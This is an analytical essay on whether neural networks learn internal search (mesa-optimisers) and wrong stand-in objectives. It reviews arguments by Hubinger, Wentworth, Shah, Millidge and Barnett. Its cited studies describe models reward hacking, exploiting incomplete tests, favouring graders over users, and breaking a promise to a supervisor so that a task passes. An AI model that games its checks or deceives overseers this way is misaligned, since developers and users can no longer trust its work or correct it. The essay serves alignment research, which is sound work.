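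Evolution is another exception, because a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution has to favour compact designs. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, and modern networks have more parameters than they need. Vendrov thinks future training methods could reintroduce such a bottleneck, for instance by spreading training across many machines that can exchange little data. A commenter thought he overemphasised the genome, since search seems central to what people can do. Vendrov credited human success to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. He also pointed to AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II well but very likely does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

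Vendrov's argument also applies only to systems that compare candidates. A thermostat acts on the difference between the current temperature and the desired one, without trying out alternatives. His argument does not rule out that training could produce a far more capable controller of this kind, with a clear internal objective but no search.

### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defined general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a wide range of possible goals and returns a plan that scores well on it. He replied that critics had wrongly pictured search as making up complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is indeed inefficient.

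Planning a trip to the grocery store illustrates the difference. Someone with a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then notices that frozen food has to go straight home, and so settles on the end of the day. There are many stores, so the choice of store can wait. The planner never compares finished plans. If a plan has ten features with five options each, there are 9,765,625 complete plans, but someone who can settle one feature at a time looks at only 50 options. One reader asked whether solving each small problem still requires guessing. Wentworth replied that guessing is fine there, because most of the work is breaking the large problem into small ones.

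This kind of search needs heuristics to decide where to look, and Wentworth argues that general methods exist for producing them. The best understood is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and use the solution of the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, for example, an exit three squares east and four north is 5 squares away in a straight line if the walls are ignored. A program that has to go around the walls can still use this distance, by first exploring the squares where it is shortest. The same method works for any start and any exit. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, looking for free time first helps with planning a holiday as well as a shopping trip.

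His other argument is that one general procedure can solve both a problem and the smaller problems within it. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any pair of cities can do both. A network that stores one such procedure and calls it repeatedly needs less space than a network with a separate method for each subproblem. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis added that agents also benefit from generality because they often face situations for which they cannot have memorised a response. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this.

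Under these replies, search has less overhead, but the evaluator is no shorter. Suppose ten tasks each have a direct policy of 1,000 units, and that one search procedure and one generator, 200 units together, serve all ten. Search is then shorter if the evaluators average less than 980 units, compared with the earlier limit of 800. Search with evaluators of 990 units per task would still be longer than the direct policies, and the direct policies could share parts too. A general-purpose search also needs to be given a goal, and "write a good story" doesn't specify which plans succeed.

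Wentworth's argument against the compactness argument probably works best when applied to subproblems. A story may have no compact objective while many of the problems inside it do. In a detective story, for example, the culprit must have had time to reach the house, and no witness can have seen him elsewhere. A network could search for a timetable that meets those conditions even if it chose the plot and the tone without search. It would then contain internal search, but with a different short objective for each subproblem and no objective for the story as a whole.

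Vendrov said that the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting internal search, despite the computation it requires. He found the argument from general methods for producing heuristics strong. He thought the argument from subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their own results back into themselves, and not for transformers, the design behind most language models. Vendrov and Wentworth also disagreed about what counts as search. In the comments on his own essay, Vendrov had objected that Wentworth's definition would cover Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves simultaneous equations without considering any alternatives. Wentworth answered that he did treat search and a narrow notion of optimisation as roughly the same thing. When another commenter objected that the definition seemed to cover even lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excluded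 methods that work only for a few kinds of problem.

### Whether training favours short programs

Vendrov believed that gradient descent favours a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) because of weight decay, a common rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. He made no concession on program length. A small norm doesn't guarantee a short description. For example, a million different parameters of about 0.001 each have a norm of about 1 but a very long description, while a single parameter of 1,000 among zeros has a norm of 1,000 but takes only a few characters to write down.

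Wentworth expects short programs because a policy that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary. A larger share of all possible settings then implements that policy, so training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that, if so, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but he put the practical limit at about half. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought half was already a lot. He added that the freedom may lie in combinations of parameters, which engineers cannot simply delete. He also described calculations that link the breadth of a solution to how few independent features the network has and how small they are. He thought this looked like a measure of complexity, but wasn't sure it was the length of the shortest program. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two measures would be a crux for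 him.

If Vendrov is right that training has no preference for short programs, his point weakens the compactness argument as much as the compression argument. The size of the evaluator would then make search neither more likely in a maze-solver that needs ten units for it nor less likely in a story-writer that needs 900. Using program length to predict search in mazes, or its absence in fiction, requires assuming that gradient descent favours short programs.

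### When a long evaluator is also an expensive one

The case against search would then rest on the evaluator's running time, which is separate from its length. A spelling checker contains a long list of words but can look one up almost instantly. A program that decides whether White wins a chess position with perfect play can be very short, since it only has to try every continuation, but for most positions it would take impractically long to finish. So the compactness of an objective does not by itself determine how long each comparison in a search takes.

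In some networks, however, the two properties are linked. A simple network without loops uses each parameter once per answer, so to compare twenty candidates it needs twenty copies of its evaluator. If the direct policy takes 1,000 units and the search procedure and generator take 200, search is smaller only if each copy takes less than 40 units. The checkmate rule still fits easily, but a standard of good judgement is far too large. The copies add many parameters to the network but little to its shortest description, because "make twenty copies" is a short instruction.

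Transformers partly escape this limit. They apply the same parameters at every position in a text, so a single evaluator could check candidates at several positions. A model that writes out its attempts can also rerun that evaluator after each token, which gives it a kind of loop. Hubinger and colleagues expected that being able to store and recall intermediate results would favour learned optimisers, because it gives a network more time to finish its computations.

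This point came up because of OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. Shah had said that search is less efficient than heuristics and that developers would select very hard for efficiency. Another writer called this ironic in retrospect, but Shah stood by it. He had long expected early powerful systems to be expensive to run, and he said that getting better results by thinking for longer is different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace to redirect the search. A larger budget weakens Vendrov's argument as it applies to such systems, because it gives them time to compare more candidates, but they still need some way to tell which one is best.

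The evaluator need not be the true standard. The second premise requires only that it be good enough to make the search worthwhile, which in training means good enough on the training examples. If an evaluator of 300 units agreed with human judges on those examples, the whole search would be 500 units long, half the length of the direct policy. Shah's Alignment Newsletter allowed for this outcome, saying that pressure towards heuristics and proxies makes a learned optimiser less likely, but that if one arises anyway, its internal objective is more likely to be a proxy.

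## The case that the risk moves to the learned stand-in objective

If training finds a short evaluator that fits the training examples, the network can still search when the task has no compact objective, but it will search for whatever that evaluator scores highly. On this view, the danger in legal rulings and fiction is that the network will search capably for the wrong thing.

Much of this case comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who devoted a section of their 2019 paper to why a learned optimiser might acquire an objective different from the base objective. They did not single out tasks without a compact objective, so applying their reasons to such tasks is again partly a reconstruction.

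### Agreement that holds only in training

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might still go to the door, in which case its objective is robustly aligned. If it instead goes to the red objects with equal skill, its objective is pseudo-aligned, meaning it agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond it.

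In symbols, let θ be the network's parameters, π_θ the policy it follows, O_base the base objective and O_int the internal objective. If the network always finds the best policy by its own objective, training chooses

θ* = the θ for which E[O_base(π_θ)] is highest, where

π_θ = the policy π for which E[O_int(π | θ)] is highest.

The internal objective appears only in the second line. Training scores the policy, so it cannot select between two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

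Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show several ways this can happen. If the robot's internal objective is the number of dusty floors it has swept, it cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. If it maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, it cleans well until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. They call both cases proxy alignment. In a third case, which they call suboptimality alignment, the robot's objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because its model of the world wrongly treats vacuumed dirt as destroyed, so better information would end its good behaviour.

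The base objective can also be a stand-in. Developers who want good fiction usually train on ratings, which are not the same as quality. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the programmers' intention and the base objective outer alignment, and the match between the base objective and the internal objective inner alignment. Pseudo-alignment is a failure of inner alignment. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) addresses the outer gap and predicts that it will become harder to manage as people train models on tasks whose objectives are harder to specify and as more capable models exploit subtler flaws. A task without a compact objective is exposed to both kinds of failure. If a network's internal objective matched the ratings exactly, including the raters' mistakes, the failure would be entirely one of outer alignment.

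### Why a long standard invites a stand-in

The simplest reason is that the network may be too small to hold the full standard. If the standard takes 900 units to describe and the network has space for 600, the network can hold an approximation at best. Hubinger and colleagues call this approximate alignment. A larger network eases the problem, but they suggest that capacity may be "both a blessing and a curse", since a larger network is also more likely to become a learned optimiser.

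Training data may also fail to determine the objective, a problem known as unidentifiability. Suppose a sentencing standard has forty yes-or-no provisions and the training cases depend on only thirty of them. Changing any of the other ten would not affect any training score, so 1,024 versions of the standard (2^10) fit the data equally well, and only one of them is right. By contrast, the rule for checkmate has so few parts that an ordinary collection of games tests them all.

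Training may not produce the intended objective even when the data contain enough information to identify it. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so training, which selects on behaviour, cannot favour one over the other.

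*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a small experimental illustration. Its agents had to find cheese in mazes where the cheese normally lay in a corner or on a dish. On test levels where the cheese lay elsewhere, the policies that did badly at finding it did well at reaching the corner or the dish, although the training reward was only for finding the cheese. These agents could still navigate mazes but went to the wrong target. The experiment measured behaviour, though, and such behaviour can also arise without internal search.

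Training may also favour a proxy because it can take less computation at run time. A network that evaluated candidates by the full base objective would have to work out, on every run, how each feature of a candidate bears on that objective. Training can do this work in advance by building in a proxy based on features that usually go with success. Hubinger and colleagues say this helps only if the link between proxy and objective is fairly stable, but that an imperfect proxy may still perform better if it frees enough computation for better planning.

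Suppose a network can use 1,000 units of computation to judge candidates, and one candidate in ten is good. If the full standard takes 100 units to apply, the network can judge ten candidates, and it finds a good one about 65% of the time. With a proxy that takes 10 units, it can judge a hundred. Suppose the proxy approves 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. It will then approve about nine good candidates and four or five bad ones, so an approved candidate picked at random is good about 67% of the time. The proxy does slightly better despite its mistakes, provided that generating the extra candidates takes no computation.

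For this reason Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". It makes learned optimisers less likely, but in those that do arise it favours proxies that are quick to compute. The same problem applies to Vendrov's argument from the fixed budget of modern networks. If that budget makes search rarer, it also pushes any remaining search towards an evaluator that is fast rather than accurate.

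Evolution is their main example of proxies that save computation. People care about food, company, mates and avoiding pain rather than about spreading their genes. These proxies are fairly easy to pursue directly, and they correlated well with survival and reproduction in the environment of early humans. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

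"Spread your genes" is also a very short instruction, but it was not a compact objective for early humans, because they had no sensory evidence that DNA existed. To pursue it, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects genetic fitness. Pain and hunger need much less description because they refer directly to sensory input. The example therefore also fits tasks scored by readers' ratings, which the finished network doesn't receive as input.

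Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog essay for general readers, predicts that proxies will be the normal result, because selection keeps the first halfway decent objective it reaches. Evolution could not give reptiles the goal of spreading their alleles, because reptiles had no concept of an allele. It gave animals a sex drive instead, which tracked reproduction well until people invented contraceptives. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious about machine learning. They expect proxies to appear early, since a network needs extra machinery to model how a proxy relates to the true objective as well as pursue it. But they allow that further training might improve the objective.

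The last reason is simplicity. Many more objectives agree with the base objective in training than agree with it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that the simplest objective that agrees in training will usually be simpler than any that agrees everywhere. A base objective with a long description also has far more possible shorter alternatives than one with a short description. There are about a million binary strings shorter than 20 bits and about a trillion shorter than 40, although most of them describe nothing useful.

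When this argument first appeared online, a reader objected that a network in a varied environment may need different proxies for different situations, along with rules for trading them off, and that the whole set could take more space than the true objective. Human values, which include complicated wishes about status, suggest as much. The reply was that training tests the objective on a finite set of cases, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the simplest objective to fit them all were exactly the base objective. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a preference for short programs becomes safer as training covers more of the cases that matter. A preference for fast programs lacks this advantage, because the fastest program that fits the data might be a table of stored answers, which is useless on any new case.

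### Two probabilities

The previous argument concerned how likely a network is to search at all. The mechanisms above concern how likely a searching network is to have the wrong objective. The chance of both is the product:

P(search and wrong objective) = P(search) × P(wrong objective, given search).

The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured either factor.

| Task | Chance of search | Chance of a wrong objective, given search | Chance of both |
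|---|---|---|---|
| Compact objective | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| No compact objective, search half as likely | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| No compact objective, search rare | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Search is half as likely in the second row as in the first, yet the joint risk is higher. In the third row, search is so rare that the joint risk is a third of its level in the first. With a second factor of 0.80, the joint risk equals that of the first row when the chance of search is 0.15. Because the second factor can never exceed 1, the joint risk must be lower than in the first row if the chance of search is below 0.12, however bad the stand-ins are.

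Lacking a compact objective could therefore make learned optimisers both less likely to arise and more dangerous if they do. The overall risk goes up only if the danger grows by a larger factor than the likelihood shrinks.

The product also leaves out how much harm a wrong objective does. At the same joint probability, a story-writing network whose search favours length produces tedious stories, while an agent with a similar flaw and control over a company's accounts could do far more damage.

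### What the stand-in might be

The simplest stand-in is a set of surface features, such as length, fluency and a confident tone. The best evidence on these comes from reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between answers and then used to score another network's answers during its training. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested seven of them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Annotators had scored one text in each pair higher for creativity, style or emotional effect, and the researchers had removed texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length. Standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of model reaches about 95% on an older benchmark where the task is to spot factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions.

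The drop suggests that these models learned to detect mistakes but learned very little about good writing. Some of the drop may reflect disagreement about taste, since only two of three annotators had to agree on each pair. However, one reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs, while the other two of that type reached only 57% and 63%.

Networks trained against such judges learn the habits those judges reward. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a writing model trained on a reward model's direct scores learned to add explanations and praise of its own work to its answers. These additions were, on average, about seven times as long as those of a model trained by the study's own method (417 against 58). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits in fiction that its training procedure had to penalise.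 They include stories that continue through several epilogues after their natural end, and stories in which an entire society organised around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering becomes an allegory for one emotional lesson.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used two families of small language models to judge stories. Both favoured longer stories when asked which was more creative, and after training they no longer applied the phrase "more creative" with any stable meaning. A network that used such a judge as its evaluator would search by a criterion that shifts from one comparison to the next.

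In all these studies, the evaluator was separate from the network that generated the text, and none of them tested whether that network compared candidates internally. The studies are evidence about which criteria training extracts from human preferences. If a network did learn an internal evaluator from the same preferences, that evaluator would plausibly have some of the same faults.

A more sophisticated stand-in is a model of human approval. The network predicts how a reader will react to each candidate and selects the one with the best predicted reaction. A language model might need to learn little more to represent this objective, because it has already learned a good deal about readers from its training text. Approval and quality differ wherever a reader can be misled, for instance by a legal opinion that cites a precedent confidently but wrongly.

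A model of the grader is a closely related stand-in. The grader is whatever process assigns the score in training, such as a person, a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader when its preferences conflict with those of users or developers. Ordinary behaviour can't show this, because a model that aims at the intended result and one that aims at the grader's verdict act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended result.

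The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favours a certain coding style and users who favour the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the style, then

gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for),

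and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The same method works with the developers in place of the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over fourteen coding evaluations, grew during training, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

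They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

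The reasoning in one transcript comes close to a small internal search. The late checkpoint considered reporting honestly that it could not complete the task, predicted that the grader's tests would then fail, and chose to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often. Their results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some evaluations. They also warn that a model may attend to graders in coding and rely on what pleases users in ordinary conversation. The results therefore don't show which stand-in a fiction-writing model would learn.

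A network can adopt a stand-in objective while still representing the intended standard. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests and tracked their abilities during training. The models first became better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about the difference between the two. They began to exploit the tests regularly only after that. By the end, 86% of solutions passed the incomplete tests, but only 12% passed the complete tests, down from a peak of 49%.

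Lack of room cannot explain that result, since the models had learned to judge correctness. The base objective rewarded the wrong thing and the models learned what it rewarded, which makes this a failure of outer alignment. Programming tasks have unusually clear criteria, yet stand-ins appeared there too, so the chance of a wrong objective may already be high when a compact objective exists. If that chance were 0.6 instead of the 0.3 used in the calculation above, the first row of the table would come to 0.24, and the 0.16 in the second row would be an improvement.

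### Whether training would keep a poor evaluator

Critics can answer that an evaluator too poor to help would not survive training, because the network would score better without it. If a direct policy with the same budget gave a good answer 30% of the time, training would favour it over a search with the poor evaluator described earlier, which succeeded about 21% of the time. With one good candidate in ten, the search would match the direct policy only if its evaluator approved about 80% of the good candidates and no more than 20% of the bad ones. If a task's standard is so long that no evaluator within the budget is that accurate, training will probably not produce a search, and so there would be no stand-in objective.

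This objection rules out proxies that are poor everywhere. But training tests an evaluator only on training cases, so it can keep one that is excellent on those cases and no better than chance on others. For example, the human sex drive was a very good guide to reproduction for as long as selection was shaping it. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a network trained directly to predict its reward would face this problem, because the data still don't determine what it should predict in unfamiliar situations.

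The objection still has force where training is varied. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour internal search, but a short proxy is unlikely to do well on thousands of dissimilar cases unless it captures much of the true standard. Varied training therefore tends to weed out bad evaluators as well as reward search. The position needs training that is broad enough to reward search but still misses cases, encountered in later use, where the proxy fails.

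Blind spots of that kind are easiest to find in the grader. If the people or models that rate stories consistently prefer longer ones, a network that searches for length will keep earning high scores however many stories the developers add. Extra variety removes a stand-in only if some of the new cases penalise it, and none will penalise a stand-in that copies the grader's mistakes. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a broader set of training tasks may not stop a model from pursuing the grader's verdict, because a model that predicts the grader correctly scores well on all of them.

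## The case that capable systems may have no separate objective at all

Several researchers think a system could pursue a goal skilfully, even in new situations, without any one part of it being the objective. The arguments so far leave out this possibility, because they assume that a network either searches using an internal objective or maps inputs to answers without optimising anything. If these researchers are right, whether a task has a compact objective would matter less to the risk than those arguments suggest, since a system could go wrong without having an evaluator.

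### Systems that don't divide into two parts

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah guessed very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without further work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). One of his reasons was that many arguments for the risk assume that an AI system divides into an objective function and a model of the world. He doubted that future systems would divide this way. Since he also thought artificial general intelligence was likely to be a mesa-optimiser, he was presumably using that word more loosely than its strict definition.

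In the discussion beneath Hubinger and colleagues' post on which tasks favour learned optimisers, one participant suggested that a trained system might have broad abilities that it can apply in fairly unfamiliar domains, yet not consist of "two clean parts", an objective and a set of capabilities. There would then be no single obvious answer to what it optimises for outside its training data. The participant gave the example of people, most of whom never think about what their ultimate goal is, while those who do tend to be unsure. Someone may want a family and later decide to devote their life to public service because they find it more fulfilling.

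Another participant asked whether such a system would be much more efficient than one with two cleanly separated parts. If it wouldn't be, and separation proved safer, developers could use tools for inspecting networks to force it. The first participant replied that the messy kind would probably be more efficient, since humans and animals don't seem to divide cleanly, but that developers may well build something easier to interpret than evolution did. The questioner also thought it dangerous to let a system change its objective on its own. Even one that seemed to follow norms might change its mind, like an unstrategic person who reads something on the internet and decides to become strategic. The first participant said messy systems might be more dangerous because their objectives change, or safer because people could persuade them to adopt better ones.

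The human example is weaker than it looks, because someone who gives up the idea of a family for more fulfilling public service may have been pursuing fulfilment all along and changed only the means. But nobody can state what fulfilment consists of, and an observer who is free to redefine the goal whenever someone changes course can fit a goal to any life, just as one can fit an objective to a bottle cap. The example shows that a very capable system can exist without anyone being able to point to its objective, but it leaves open whether gradient descent builds such systems.

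### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), an essay Beren Millidge wrote for Conjecture, the AI safety company where he worked, distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation and allows for systems that combine them. A direct optimiser works out the best response when a situation arises. A chess player does this by calculating that if White takes the knight, Black recaptures, and then the white rook has no defender. An amortised optimiser has learned from many solved examples which answers go with which situations. A grandmaster in a one-minute game mostly plays like this, seeing a good move without comparing it with others.

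A direct optimiser runs an internal search, scoring candidate actions with an evaluator V. An amortised optimiser instead learns from a set D of situations x, each paired with a good answer a*. Training finds

φ* = the φ for which the average of L(a*, f_φ(x)) over D is lowest,

where f_φ is a network with parameters φ, and L measures how far its answer is from the recorded one. From then on the system just computes its answer from x with those parameters, and V plays no part. In reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies the right answers, the reward guides the changes to the network instead.

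The name "amortisation" comes from spreading a cost over many uses. If training takes a million units of computation, a direct search takes 100 per answer and the trained network takes 1, then after about 10,100 answers (1,000,000 ÷ 99) the network has saved as much computation as its training took.

Amortisation suits tasks without a compact objective because it can learn from good answers, which courts and publishers have supplied in large numbers, and needs no way to score new ones. But even with unlimited computation, an amortised optimiser reaches only the best prediction of what its data contain, whereas a direct optimiser finds the best answer there is. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain no such book, so a better model of the data only imitates more closely what people today would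 write if they speculated about one.

Direct optimisation does very well in board games but struggles where there are very many options, where chance plays a large part or where the system can observe only some of its surroundings. Engineers therefore combine it with amortised optimisation. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a trained network picks out promising moves for the search to start from, and a learned estimate of a position's value means the search need not play every line to the end. People seem to mix the two methods more flexibly. They act on habit when a task is familiar or their minds are overloaded, and they plan when it is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that is mainly amortised, though he says he is highly uncertain.

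In such a hybrid, search might contribute almost nothing to most answers and a great deal to a few. That undermines the idea that a network either searches or doesn't, but the hybrid can still have a separate objective. AlphaGo's value estimate is an evaluator, and winning at Go is a clearly defined objective. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation doesn't settle whether a hybrid has an objective that someone could identify.

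In the Conjecture essay, Millidge explains how learned optimisers might emerge by asking whether amortised training can produce a direct optimiser inside the network. He thought this would be quite hard within a single pass (one computation from input to output), because a pass has a fixed length and no loops. He thought it could also happen across many passes, a route open to models that reason at length before they answer.

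### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to work by Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argued that people use "optimiser" for two clusters of processes, although he had no precise formal statement of the difference. He said that Hubinger and colleagues had explicitly ruled out one of the clusters, and he did not think that choice was obviously right.

Selection considers many candidates and keeps the best. Control steers towards a target as it goes. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards more heat and so tends to reach its target, but it can't visit several places, compare them and return to the hottest. Simple controllers, such as a thermostat, follow a rule like

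adjustment = k × (target − reading),

where k is a fixed number. The target is explicit, although there is no search.

A system can also lack both. The three designs below would all collect keys in an open room, and an onlooker might not be able to tell them apart. Only the first is an optimiser under the strict definition.

| Design | How it collects keys | Where its objective is |
|---|---|---|
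| Selection | Lists possible routes, predicts how many keys each would yield and takes the best | In the evaluator that counts keys |
| Control | Measures the distance to the nearest key and moves so that it shrinks | In the distance it measures |
| Heuristics | Walks towards any key in sight and otherwise follows the wall | In no single part |

### Whether the 2019 definition is too narrow

The heuristics in the last row come from Matthew Barnett. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), he argued that the strict definition excludes real cases of the failure it was meant to explain. His example was a game he had proposed that September, in which an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, and a small network without loops could learn to do it. An observer would probably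 take the network for a planner that prefers having more keys, but the network selects only at its last layer, where it takes the action with the highest output.

Barnett also thought the definition excludes human beings, who are supposed to be its prime example. He guessed that the brain considers at most three or four options before acting and relies mostly on heuristics. A critic objected that the September 11 attackers must have searched explicitly for a plan. Barnett agreed that someone who lists options and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count, but he had in mind ordinary behaviour such as walking around or working at a job. The critic replied that choosing among those few options may be what trains the heuristics, and so be the most important part, and asked why an objective stored in a brain's connections shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that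 if something is explicit, people can easily extract it, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", which covers any system that, once in use, does something so far from its training objective that people would rather it had failed completely. The critic twice asked for a realistic example without a learned optimiser, and Barnett conceded that he had not argued the point adequately. He fell back on the argument that if humans are dangerous but are not mesa-optimisers, danger doesn't require a mesa-optimiser. The inference is valid, but it depends on his claim about brains, which neither side could settle.

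On AXRP, Hubinger described the strict definition as very mechanistic. In an exchange with Mikulik, he said that a bag of heuristics probably wouldn't count as a mesa-optimiser, but that he would count heuristics that guide a planning process. So AlphaGo's method would qualify if a network had learned it.

Mikulik, who helped write the definition, was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers. He cared instead about the claim that an agent's intrinsic goals generally differ from the reward used to train it. This requires only a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion by which training selected it. Humans are consistent with this claim, since they want food and company rather than copies of their genes, whatever form those wants take in the brain.

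Shah sorted the possibilities by how much they assume. The most general is that a system generalises badly in some arbitrary way, and the most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He worried about the case between them, where it makes sense to call the system goal-directed and its goal differs from the base objective. He feared that readers of the 2019 paper would instead worry about the most specific case and test their proposed solutions only against that. Mikulik replied that he usually meant the middle case himself when he said "mesa-optimiser", though he acknowledged that this was strictly "sinful".

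Shah and Mikulik disagreed about how much theory to keep. Shah held that if "mesa-optimiser" doesn't fit humans, researchers should fall back on talking about malign generalisation until they have something better. Mikulik thought it was worth talking about goals even without an exact account of what they are, and he expected solutions to come from definite views about how agents work inside. The choice affects what researchers try. As Barnett pointed out, a tool for finding the objective inside a network won't succeed if the network has no explicit objective.

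### Wrong aims without a search

The middle case needs some protection against attributing goals to systems that don't have them. One way is to change the situation so that two possible goals call for different behaviour, as Barnett designed his game to do. Suppose a training level has three keys and ten chests, and the agent has time for ten stops, each at a key or a chest. An agent that cares about chests collects the three keys and opens three chests, earning 3. An agent that cares only about keys also collects all three, then opens chests as it bumps into them, and also earns 3. Now suppose a test level has ten keys and three chests. The first agent still earns 3, in six stops. The second spends all ten stops on keys and earns nothing.

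Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be striking evidence of misalignment. Mikulik called the proposal one of the best so far, but warned that a positive result would not automatically mean the agent was a mesa-optimiser.

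An early result of this kind came in 2022 from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents tended to run past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. The 2025 experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* showed the same pattern, with agents going to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. These results support Mikulik's claim about goals and reward. A developer who wanted agents to reach the coin or the cheese would have the same problem whether or not the agents chose their actions by search.

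A calculation of the overall risk therefore needs a second term, for systems that have learned the wrong aim but do not search:

P(wrong aim) = P(search) × P(wrong aim, given search) + P(no search) × P(wrong aim, given no search).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network that searches acquires a wrong aim 80% of the time, and one that doesn't search acquires a wrong aim 30% of the time. If lacking a compact objective cuts the chance of search from 40% to 5%, the chance of a searching network with a wrong aim falls from 32% to 4%. But the chance of a non-searching network with a wrong aim rises from 18% to about 29%, so the total chance of a wrong aim falls only from 50% to about 33%.

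Even that may be too hopeful, because some of the reasons a searcher acquires a stand-in objective also apply to direct policies. If training never tests some provisions of a sentencing standard, training scores can't be used to tell whether an amortised policy follows them, just as the scores can't be used to correct an evaluator that omits those provisions.

### What search would still add

The calculation treats a wrong aim as equally bad whether or not the system searches. That is probably a mistake, because a system that searches is more likely to achieve its wrong aim. For example, suppose two agents wrongly aim for keys, and a pane of glass stands between each agent and a key. The heuristic agent walks towards the key and stays pressed against the glass. The other agent plans its route and has learned that it can't walk through glass, so it goes round and reaches the key.

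Hubinger and colleagues point out that a learned optimiser can adjust its actions to a new situation immediately, without further training. The Conjecture essay adds that a direct optimiser with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortised one can go only as far as its training generalises. Millidge concludes that amortised systems are probably much safer and that their behaviour tends to stay close to what they did before. CoinRun is consistent with the second claim but is a reason for caution about the first, because the agents went wrong by running to the right, as they had before.

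The size of search's advantage is uncertain. One participant in the 2019 discussion held that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance. In response to the hash game, the participant restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks but admitted they couldn't define "realistic". If the claim is right, a large enough set of heuristics would also get around the glass.

Search can matter even if a system rarely uses it. If the system, like people, plans mainly when a situation is new, it might search in one decision out of a hundred, and that could be the decision in which its training is least reliable. Whether a system searches also affects how engineers can learn what it pursues. They could in principle find a planner's evaluator and check what it measures, but with a bundle of heuristics they may have to move the keys and chests in the agent's environment and watch where it goes.

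## Is it easier to learn to judge an answer than to produce one?

Training can improve a network's answers by making it better at producing an answer in one attempt, or by building an evaluator that picks the best of several attempts. Internal search is likely only where the evaluator is easier to learn. People who expect networks to search when writing legal rulings and fiction have to assume that this is often the case, while their critics assume that better single attempts are usually easier to learn.

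### Puzzles, proofs and mazes

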